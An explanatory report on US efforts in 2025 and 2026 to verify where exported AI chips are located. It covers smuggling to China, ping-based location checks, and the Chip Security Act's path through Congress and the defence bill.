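# Location verification for exported AI chips: how the US government and Nvidia took it up in 2025

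## Chip smuggling and the idea of checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking which country an advanced AI chip is in after its export. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train and run large AI models; the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Companies need a US government licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. Smugglers have sent them there anyway, and enforcement officials mostly cannot tell where a chip goes after it reaches its first buyer. Location verification would use evidence from the chip itself to show where it is. Researchers at a few think tanks developed the idea in 2024, and during 2025 it appeared in two companion bills in Congress, the White House's AI Action Plan and software that Nvidia built for its customers.

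### What the export controls forbid

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the early history of the controls on AI chips in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The Commerce Department imposed controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them and began to require licences for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. The requirement covers AI chips above set performance levels if they contain American components or if their makers used American tools or software. It therefore applies to nearly every leading AI chip, including one made in Taiwan and sold by a Singaporean distributor.

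Under the rules, a company that resells a chip across a border, or transfers it to a new owner in the same country, may need a licence just as the first exporter did. A supplier also needs a licence to sell to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips will be kept in another country. Officials call it diversion when a legally exported chip ends up in a place, or with a user, not allowed under the terms of its export.

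The list of countries has shifted over the years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and for the next eighteen months, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters could not be sure which parts of it still held. The agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), settled the matter with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026. BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips bound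 for American-owned companies there escape the requirement, provided that certain reports reach BIS. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence". The chips are the same.)

The November rule also covers computing power that reaches China without any chip crossing its border. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will supply large volumes of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Location checks can help with the older problem of chips being physically moved, but not with this one, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre while they stay at the location listed in their export papers.

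### How a chip drops out of view

Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, said in an interview with Emily Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that American companies design most of the AI chips used abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American law enforcement has few chances to inspect them or intervene. He added that the designer often does not deal with the company that will run the chip. A chip may be sold to a server manufacturer, which mounts it in a machine, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the end user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity.

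A seller in the middle of this chain knows its own customer and perhaps not much more, and American law gives it little reason to find out. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. A company that asks few questions is therefore safer from prosecution than one that asks many and discovers a problem. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. As a result, chip firms often do not know where their products end up, even though they have the money and the position to trace them.

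Exporters check their buyers' names against the Entity List, BIS's list of blacklisted organisations. According to CNAS, this stops little smuggling because anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler formed a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see. The inspection correctly found the chips at their declared location, but the smuggler then shipped them to China.

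Other methods are even simpler. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they buy through several distributors at once and relabel shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that maps illicit trade, found that smugglers were still using routes through universities and Southeast Asian ports in September 2026. Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

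According to Feldgoise, BIS can learn about diverted chips from trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, confessions by companies that have broken the rules, and its officers' checks on end users abroad. These sources do produce cases, and the Justice Department has brought several indictments. But the agency is small for the job. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, a total budget of $191 million in 2025 and, as of May 2024, reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly restrict what it can investigate inside China. American authorities have tried hiding tracking devices in shipments, a tactic that Reuters uncovered and that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses.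 Hidden trackers only help with shipments that officials already suspect, so a routine check by the chip itself looked attractive for the many others.

### The papers of 2024

When BIS tightened its export controls in October 2023, it also asked industry to propose ways of enforcing them partly through the chips themselves. Chips with a hardware feature that could limit their use in training dangerous AI models might win an exemption. In response, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The module would stop the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. They argued that much of the necessary circuitry was already on the market, but that nobody had designed it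 to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that the extra engineering would take 18 months at best and four years at worst.

Later in 2024 Brass and Aarne examined how much of one part of this programme could be achieved soon. Most later work builds on their paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Its most useful contribution was to separate the task of finding an unknown chip anywhere in the world from that of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. The first task is hard, and the paper leaves several parts of it unsolved. The second is much easier because it requires only a rough location. A regulator who wants to know whether a chip is in China does not need a street address. Brass and Aarne thought it was worth adding this narrower check to chips as soon as possible.

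Their main finding was that location verification seemed feasible with software alone. Nvidia's chips, and probably AMD's, already contain security processors that can hold keys and perform cryptographic operations, so a firmware update might be enough. They estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. This was based on admittedly rough figures of several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. Three dozen servers at the top of those ranges would cost about $810,000 over three years, which fits the estimate but leaves little for the time of engineers and officials. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a later IAPS estimate was for 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5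 million annually, so even one year would cost more than the original estimate for several. The upper figure would be about a fifteenth of BIS's 2025 budget, but the system would still be cheap by the standards of governments and chipmakers.

By December 2024 CNAS was recommending country-level location verification, which it said chipmakers could implement immediately. It treated more ambitious devices, such as chips that stop working when a licence expires, as matters for research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, stressed what an honest owner might gain. Location checks would let a company show at low cost that it still has its chips, and a government that knew this would have less reason to extend controls to whole countries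 that smugglers pass through. By this reasoning, working location checks might have removed the need for the licence requirement that BIS placed on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026.

These papers agree closely, but some of that agreement carries less weight because they share authors. Aarne co-wrote both the IAPS paper and the first CNAS report. Fist co-wrote both CNAS papers and the 2025 study with Grunewald. A small group was developing one line of thought, and few critics had examined its proposals by May 2025, when members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification a legal requirement.

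### How timing a reply shows where a chip is

These authors favour a method known by several names, including delay-based and ping-based location verification. It combines proof of the chip's identity with a measurement of its response time.

A chip can prove its identity through attestation. At the factory, the maker stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and issues a certificate for a matching public key. The chip can sign messages with its private key, and anyone who has the certificate can check the signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key. A chip can also sign a report on the software it is running, so that a distant party can detect tampering. CNAS notes that Google already uses attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Advanced AI chips already have the feature, according to the Heritage Foundation's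 *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's own documents, the private key is on the silicon itself, where it is tiny and hard to remove (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025).

Attestation gives no information about place. A valid signature from Shenzhen is identical to a valid signature from Kuala Lumpur. The timing has to supply the rest, and an unsigned technical outline that shares the IAPS paper's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out how this could work in practice. Reduced to a single server, the exchange goes like this:

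1. An operator sets up a landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, in a country where the chip is allowed to be. The chip's owner opens the firewall so that the two can communicate.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number, and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. A GPU generally cannot run the exchange by itself, so the ordinary processor in the same machine carries the messages. That processor must only pass signatures along and must never hold the key.
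4. The landmark notes the time of arrival and checks the signature against the certificate.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, keeps the shortest time and turns it into a maximum distance.

Each detail prevents a form of cheating. The owner cannot prepare a signed answer in advance and leave it on a computer near the landmark, because the number is new every time. Only the genuine chip can sign, so the message has to travel to the chip and back. The landmark does all the timing, so nobody needs to trust the chip's clock. Transformer reported that a demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips used Google cloud servers as landmarks. The operator therefore may not have to build anything new.

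The last step is a short calculation. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most half of that going out, so the distance *d* to the chip obeys

*d* ≤ 200 × *T* / 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows at most 100 km of distance. If a reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. It may be much closer, since detours or waiting may have taken up part of the 10 ms.

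Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The shortest possible round trip over fibre is 3 ms, and if the cable is reasonably direct, the chip can reply in a few milliseconds. If the chips have gone to Shenzhen instead, about 2,600 km from Singapore, no reply over fibre can arrive in less than 26 ms.

Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre. Their signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and a determined smuggler might try to use one. It is therefore safer to repeat the calculation with that speed, which no technology can exceed. A 10 ms reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km, and a reply from Shenzhen takes at least 17.3 ms.

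| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance over fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A regulator would want to rule out all of China rather than one city, so the time limit has to be based on the distance to the nearest Chinese territory. From Singapore, that is around Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, which lowers the limit to about 20 ms over fibre or 13 ms in a vacuum. A chip in Kuala Lumpur should still pass easily. The limits are tighter in Northeast Asia, where Seoul is only about 380 km from the eastern tip of China's Shandong peninsula. A chip checked from a landmark in Seoul would pass only if its reply arrived within about 3.8 ms, or 2.5 ms if the limit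 assumes vacuum speed.

IAPS worked through a case with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. The paper uses one-way times, so its formula has no division by two. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 ms, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km and rules out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km, a circle that covers much of East Asia. If the Tokyo calculation more cautiously assumes vacuum speed, the circle grows to 1,400 km. That includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a chip in Tokyo no longer passes. From their own trials with landmark timings, Brass and Aarne suspected that using vacuum speed might fail to clear nearby chips in more than half of cases. More landmarks would help, and one in Tokyo would resolve this example.

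### Why delay makes a chip look farther away and never nearer

The time that the landmark records includes the unavoidable travel time, the extra time spent in cables that do not run straight, waiting at busy routers, the time the chip takes to sign, and any delay the owner adds on purpose. An owner in Shenzhen can lengthen the total but cannot get it below the travel time, so adding delay only enlarges the circle around the landmark. A virtual private network, the usual way to appear to be in another country online, also adds delay, because it sends the traffic through an extra computer and the signature still has to come from wherever the chip is.

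This is why it is much easier to show that a chip is not in China than to find out where it is. An operator estimates a chip's position by combining circles from several landmarks, and the chip's owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. But one sufficiently fast reply to one well-placed landmark is enough to show that the chip is not in China, even if the replies to all the other landmarks are slow.

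A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow reply leaves the question open, because a chip that is where it should be but has a poor connection can produce the same reading as a smuggled one. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS traced a packet that covered 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart, by way of Stockholm and Munich. The paper also gives average round trips of about 356 ms from Seoul to Shanghai and about 349 ms from Seoul to Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times as far away. AI Frontiers suggests that a suspiciously wide circle could itself be a warning of tampering, but figures like those from Seoul mean that bad routes would cause many of these warnings. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends flagging a chip only when the readings stay suspicious for hours or days.

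The same outline would also replace the fixed speed of light in fibre with a calibrated speed. Landmarks would first ping one another across known distances and draw a curve from the results, with about 95 per cent of the observations on the safe side of it. The circles would be smaller, and fewer honest owners would fail the check. The check would also be less certain, because the limit would depend on how networks usually behave, and someone with a private line better than the public internet could appear closer than they are. Even a check based on the physical limit relies on the key staying inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary who has the hardware might extract it.

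### Satellites and internet addresses

GPS is far more accurate than timing methods, but it can be faked. IAPS puts its accuracy at roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and then reports the result. Because the civilian signals are unencrypted, anyone who broadcasts a convincing imitation can make the receiver calculate and report the wrong place. Researchers have built the equipment for about $200, and a University of Texas team once steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without its instruments showing anything wrong. GPS would also require extra hardware, and satellite signals may not reach AI chips, which sit in metal racks inside large buildings.

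Looking up a machine's internet address is cheaper but weaker. Databases match blocks of addresses to countries, but the visible address is that of the last computer to forward the traffic, so a smuggler can make a chip appear to be in Malaysia by using a relay there. IAPS cites a demonstration that fooled a related method, which relies on nearby network equipment, for less than $120. Brass and Aarne say both GPS and address lookup may be good enough for an owner with a reputation to lose and little to gain by cheating, but smugglers don't fit that description. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed whether each option was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based verification and physical inspection met all four criteria.

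## The case for a legal requirement: the Chip Security Act

Congress took up location verification in May 2025. Early that month Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips during an earlier career in particle physics, told Reuters he was preparing a bill. It would direct regulators to track exported AI chips and make sure they stayed where their licences allowed, and it would keep chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Foster said the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips.

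On 9 May Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House companion on 15 May, and Foster became its leading Democrat. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists eight sponsors, four from each party. One of them, John Moolenaar, chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026), his committee presented the bill as a response to its findings that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, used advanced Nvidia chips.

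The bill required the tracking in Foster's plan but listed the start-up lock only as one of several things for the Commerce Department to study.

### What the 2025 text would require

The *Chip Security Act*, a short bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets goals for the Secretary of Commerce but leaves most of the method open. It identifies the chips by the codes that Commerce uses to classify controlled goods. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Two related codes, ending in ".z", cover products that Commerce lists elsewhere but that also meet the AI thresholds. The bill also includes successor codes, so Commerce could not make the law ineffective by renumbering its list. The text does not exempt powerful chips sold for other purposes, such as gaming.

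Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require each of these products to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Senate companion has the same definition. "Location verification" is left undefined, as is the accuracy it must reach. On a literal reading, even an easily fooled lookup of the machine's internet address might have satisfied the law.

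The bill's 180-day deadline drew more attention than any of its other provisions. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that a working system could take as little as six months, and an objection that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The shorter estimate assumes that the chips already have the necessary hardware and only their software has to change, while the longer one is for new chip designs. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so a method that depended on redesigned chips would not qualify.

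The requirement also applies only when a chip legally changes location or owner. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre when the rule took effect would need no mechanism unless its owner lawfully sold or moved it, and an owner planning to smuggle it to Shenzhen would be unlikely to have one installed. The law would therefore affect new chips first. Those are the chips Chinese buyers most want, which makes this limitation less serious, but the law would do little about chips already abroad.

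A second duty would begin after the same 180 days. Anyone holding an export licence "or other authorization" for these chips would have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of actual or attempted tampering. Tampering includes attempts to fake or evade the location check. Even a move from one permitted country to another would have to be reported. But an exporter that needed no licence for a sale would arguably not have to report, and BIS added its licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore, both known smuggling routes, only in November 2026.

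Commerce would gain some discretionary powers. It could verify the ownership and location of exported chips in whatever way the Secretary thought appropriate. It could also keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it, and require licence holders to supply the information. These powers would also cover chips exported before the law, partly filling the gap left by the main requirement.

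The last large part of the bill would require Commerce to study additional mechanisms and report to Congress within a year. These include ways to resist tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and ways to modify how a chip works once someone has acquired it illegally. Foster's start-up lock ended up in this last category. For each method, the study would have to estimate the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new security holes and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale. If the Secretary found any of them appropriate, Commerce would have to require them within two more years. Annual reviews would follow for several years, each with recommendations on whether chips with good mechanisms could be exported to more countries.

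### Why the sponsors want a law

The sponsors' first argument is that smugglers move chips by the thousand, while BIS has only a handful of officers in Asia to look for them. More officers would help, but no realistic number could visit every rack in Southeast Asia every month, whereas a landmark server can query every chip every day. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, makes this argument in its *Action Alert* (2026). It cites a Financial Times investigation that found more than $1 billion in controlled Nvidia chips entering China in three months of 2025, and concludes that BIS cannot keep up unless technology lets companies notice diversion and the law requires them to report it.

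Grunewald and Fist observed that sellers already have a legal incentive not to ask questions. A seller that adopted location checks on its own would gain knowledge that could incriminate it, and might lose customers to a rival that offered the same performance without the checks. A legal requirement removes both problems, because every American seller has to check where its chips are and report what it finds, and none can gain business by promising not to. This seems to me the best argument for legislation over encouragement, and it holds even if most chip companies are honest.

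A Washington Examiner opinion article by supporters of the Chip Security Act applies the same reasoning to Nvidia's existing location monitoring service, which customers can choose to switch on. Honest customers may well do so, but a shell company that intends to ship its servers to China will not, so an optional service collects the least information about the buyers most likely to smuggle chips.

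Supporters also argue that each diverted chip does more damage than it used to. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If so, a Chinese developer gains more from a smuggled chip every year, and will pay more for it. FDD Action also cites a February 2026 Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

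Another of FDD Action's examples, an investigation into how chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC ended up inside a Huawei processor, is a poor match for the bill. That was a serious failure of export controls, but a location check on Nvidia's products would not have caught it. Huizenga's later drafts also exempt companies that manufacture chips without designing them, as TSMC does.

The argument most likely to appeal to the chip industry, which O'Gara and colleagues also make, is that verification would allow the United States to export more. The opening findings of the 2025 text state that better detection of smuggling would permit "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partners. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes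 innovation, says that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too".

BIS has already written one such bargain into its rules. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how the agency let companies qualify as National Validated End Users, a status that made it easier to buy chips, only if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named delay-based location verification as one possible way to do this. But the status was part of the Diffusion Rule, which was abandoned, so the bargain was barely tested.

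The Chip Security Act guarantees less than its sponsors suggest. It mentions flexibility only in findings and recommendations, and no clause requires Commerce to approve any additional exports. A July 2025 draft suggested faster licence processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, but by June 2026 this had been replaced by a general instruction to develop incentives. Exporters would have a definite duty with no guaranteed benefit in return, and the sponsors could strengthen their case considerably by writing the benefit into the law.

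Supporters also respond to privacy concerns. The Washington Examiner article says that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data, and that the bill would compel companies only to detect and report possible diversions. The article is right about the check, since a signed random number contains nothing about the customer's work. But its description of the bill leaves out Commerce's power to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. A customer might reasonably object to that record even if the check itself were harmless.

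### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a rewritten bill on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed a third version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill to which members often attach other legislation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who wants a stronger law, sets out the main clauses of the committee's text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the June wording.

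| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Proposed NDAA amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of illegal diversion to a destination of concern | The same |
| Limit on that duty | Techniques feasible at enactment | The same, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | Techniques feasible at enactment, and consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
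| Report to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information | Required when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require it |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | Must require them | May require them | May require them |

Most of the concessions were made before the committee voted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, shows that within two months of the bill's introduction its drafters had extended a 180-day deadline to one year, added a list of acceptable mechanisms and specified that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a function that lets an outside party disable a chip. They had also deleted the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, the last remaining part of Foster's start-up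 lock. Rehman assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga acknowledged more generally, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance.

One of the smallest edits had large consequences. The original bill said that a chip must be "outfitted with" a mechanism, and the July draft says "secured by" one. Nobody can outfit a chip with an audit, but an audit can help to secure it. The new verb made room for a menu that, in the June wording, has four options:

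- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for, provided that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism or combination that Commerce decides can show, "with significant confidence", that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

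The committee's version also offers a choice of inspections, company statements and pings, and Commerce would decide which to accept. The bill calls these statements "attestations", though they need not involve cryptography.

The June amendment would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. An annual inventory may be all Commerce needs from a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad, since such a company has little reason to smuggle its chips and a lot to lose. Officials could accept a statement from that company and insist on pings from a new reseller in Kuala Lumpur. But this choice of methods also means that the law no longer guarantees location verification in the sense used in the 2024 papers. A Commerce Department that disliked the idea could approve periodic audits and require nothing more.

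Periodic audits have a poor record against the people the bill is meant to stop. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company passed an inspection and shipped the chips to China anyway. Rehman mainly objects that "periodic" does not mean random. If inspectors come on a predictable date, an owner has time to borrow chips or to delay a shipment until the inspectors have left. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could still write surprise visits into its regulations, but the bill would not require it to.

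The committee's March text has a stronger reporting requirement than the original 2025 bill. The original required sellers to report only if they had credible information, so a seller who knew nothing had no duty to report. The March text requires that BIS be told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. A smuggler would cause that failure by unplugging a chip from the network, or by leaving it connected in Shenzhen and sending slow replies. The clause allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which honest owners with bad connections will need. It doesn't specify who must send the report, and the June amendment directs Commerce to ask the public about that before writing the final rule.

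The new aim also suits the technology better. The original text required "location verification" without saying how good it had to be, whereas the committee's text calls for *reliable* verification of one thing, illegal diversion to a destination of concern. In the June version, a destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. This is close to the narrower task that Brass and Aarne thought feasible. But the change could also leave gaps in reporting. Under the 2025 wording, a licence holder who learned that chips had moved from Malaysia to Thailand, or to an unapproved user in the same building, would have had to tell BIS. A reporting requirement that depends on a destination of concern might not cover either move, and smuggling routes often begin with an unexplained move to a third country.

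A Secretary could cite the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" as an order to go as far as the technology allows, or could decide that very little is practicable, in which case anyone who disagreed would have to argue about engineering. The June amendment replaces the phrase with a weaker requirement. Commerce would first study the available mechanisms and recommend a set to Congress within 210 days. The requirement would then apply only so far as it was consistent with those recommendations, so the department would in effect set the limits of its own duty. It would have to propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year, and that rule "may" include the reporting requirement that the committee's text made compulsory.

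The same amendment includes a waiver that would let the Secretary suspend any part of the section, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The test is demanding, and the waiver looks less important than the softer language in the main clause.

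Several of the limits protect customers and chipmakers while doing little to weaken enforcement. The June amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, and it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, a kill switch, or geofencing, which would restrict what a chip can do outside a set area. Ping-based verification needs none of these if the existing security processors are good enough. If they are not, the hardware clause will matter a great deal, because Commerce could not cite this law as directing it to require better processors.

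The most obvious loss is delay. If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, the original deadlines would bring the first requirement by the end of June 2027 and any further mechanisms by the end of 2029. The committee's deadlines would move those dates to the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, and the further mechanisms would depend on the Secretary choosing to act. These are outer limits, and Rehman urges supporters to press Commerce to move well ahead of them. The extra six months for the first rule would be a small loss if they produce a check that works. The extra year before the study of improvements is harder to justify, since smugglers will presumably start looking for weaknesses as soon as the first mechanisms appear.

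### Who supports it

Supporters of the bill give different reasons for it. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the country needs confidence that exported chips do not reach China's armed forces. Moolenaar cited American jobs and industry as well as security, and both he and Huizenga described the bill as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Democrats such as Foster have supported it from the beginning, which is unusual for a technology bill that imposes new duties on large American companies.

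Outside Congress, the backers include FDD Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Both want to know where the chips are, but they have little else in common. FDD Action wants the United States to win an AI race with China, while the Action Fund worries about where that race leads. Rehman adds another safety motive for tracking chips. Records of chips and their users could one day help verify an international treaty on AI, so Rehman would make the register compulsory. The sponsors have not asked for this, and it would alarm a foreign customer who already distrusts the bill.

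Companies that sell tracking technology are also in favour, and NBC News reported on a letter from a group of them in June 2026. They have a commercial interest, because a federal mandate would create customers for their products. So does GeoComply, which sells location checks and produced *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* with ASF. The paper predicts that location verification would probably become the main way of complying with the act, ahead of physical inspections. That may prove correct, but nothing in the menu of compliance methods requires it. These companies know how people try to fake a location, so their technical evidence is useful. But their assurances that the method is ready deserve less weight than CSET's favourable assessment, because CSET's researchers had no product to sell.

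By the time of the GeoComply paper, the bill had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirement untested and possibly infeasible. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet it.

The same House committee has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations to BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. It therefore relies on informants, while the Chip Security Act relies on checks.

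### The defence bill

Neither chamber appears to have voted on the Chip Security Act as a separate bill. Its sponsors have instead tried to attach it to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure that might wait years for its own vote can become law this way in a few months if negotiators from both chambers leave it in.

Huizenga first tried to get the bill passed in 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from late August, would have added it to that year's NDAA. The draft was unfinished, and a drafter had left a question beside the clause on Commerce's register of chips about what record the law was supposed to require. The bill did not become law that year. Another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, came closer but was left out of the final NDAA after Nvidia lobbied against it with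 White House support.

The second attempt has gone much further. The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA in July 2026, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's version stalled (*House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, Breaking Defense, 2026). That month, senators were preparing to add three chip bills to their version, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Beijing objected at once. In November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three such bills under consideration for the Senate's text (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

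Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also address Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which a location check cannot detect. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Being grouped with these bills probably helps the Chip Security Act, the mildest of the three, but disputes over the other two could also hurt its chances.

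Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, was the last person whose agreement the package needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted, quoting Politico. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and that the full defence package could appear within days.

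As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act had the approvals it needed to enter the final NDAA, but its exact wording was uncertain because the negotiators had not published the text. Both chambers still had to vote on the NDAA before it could go to the president. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Faisal describes a looser requirement, under which Commerce could choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. If the final text follows the June amendment, a tag like the one Warren described will be one of several options, and the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to decide who needs one.

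## The White House position: explore before requiring

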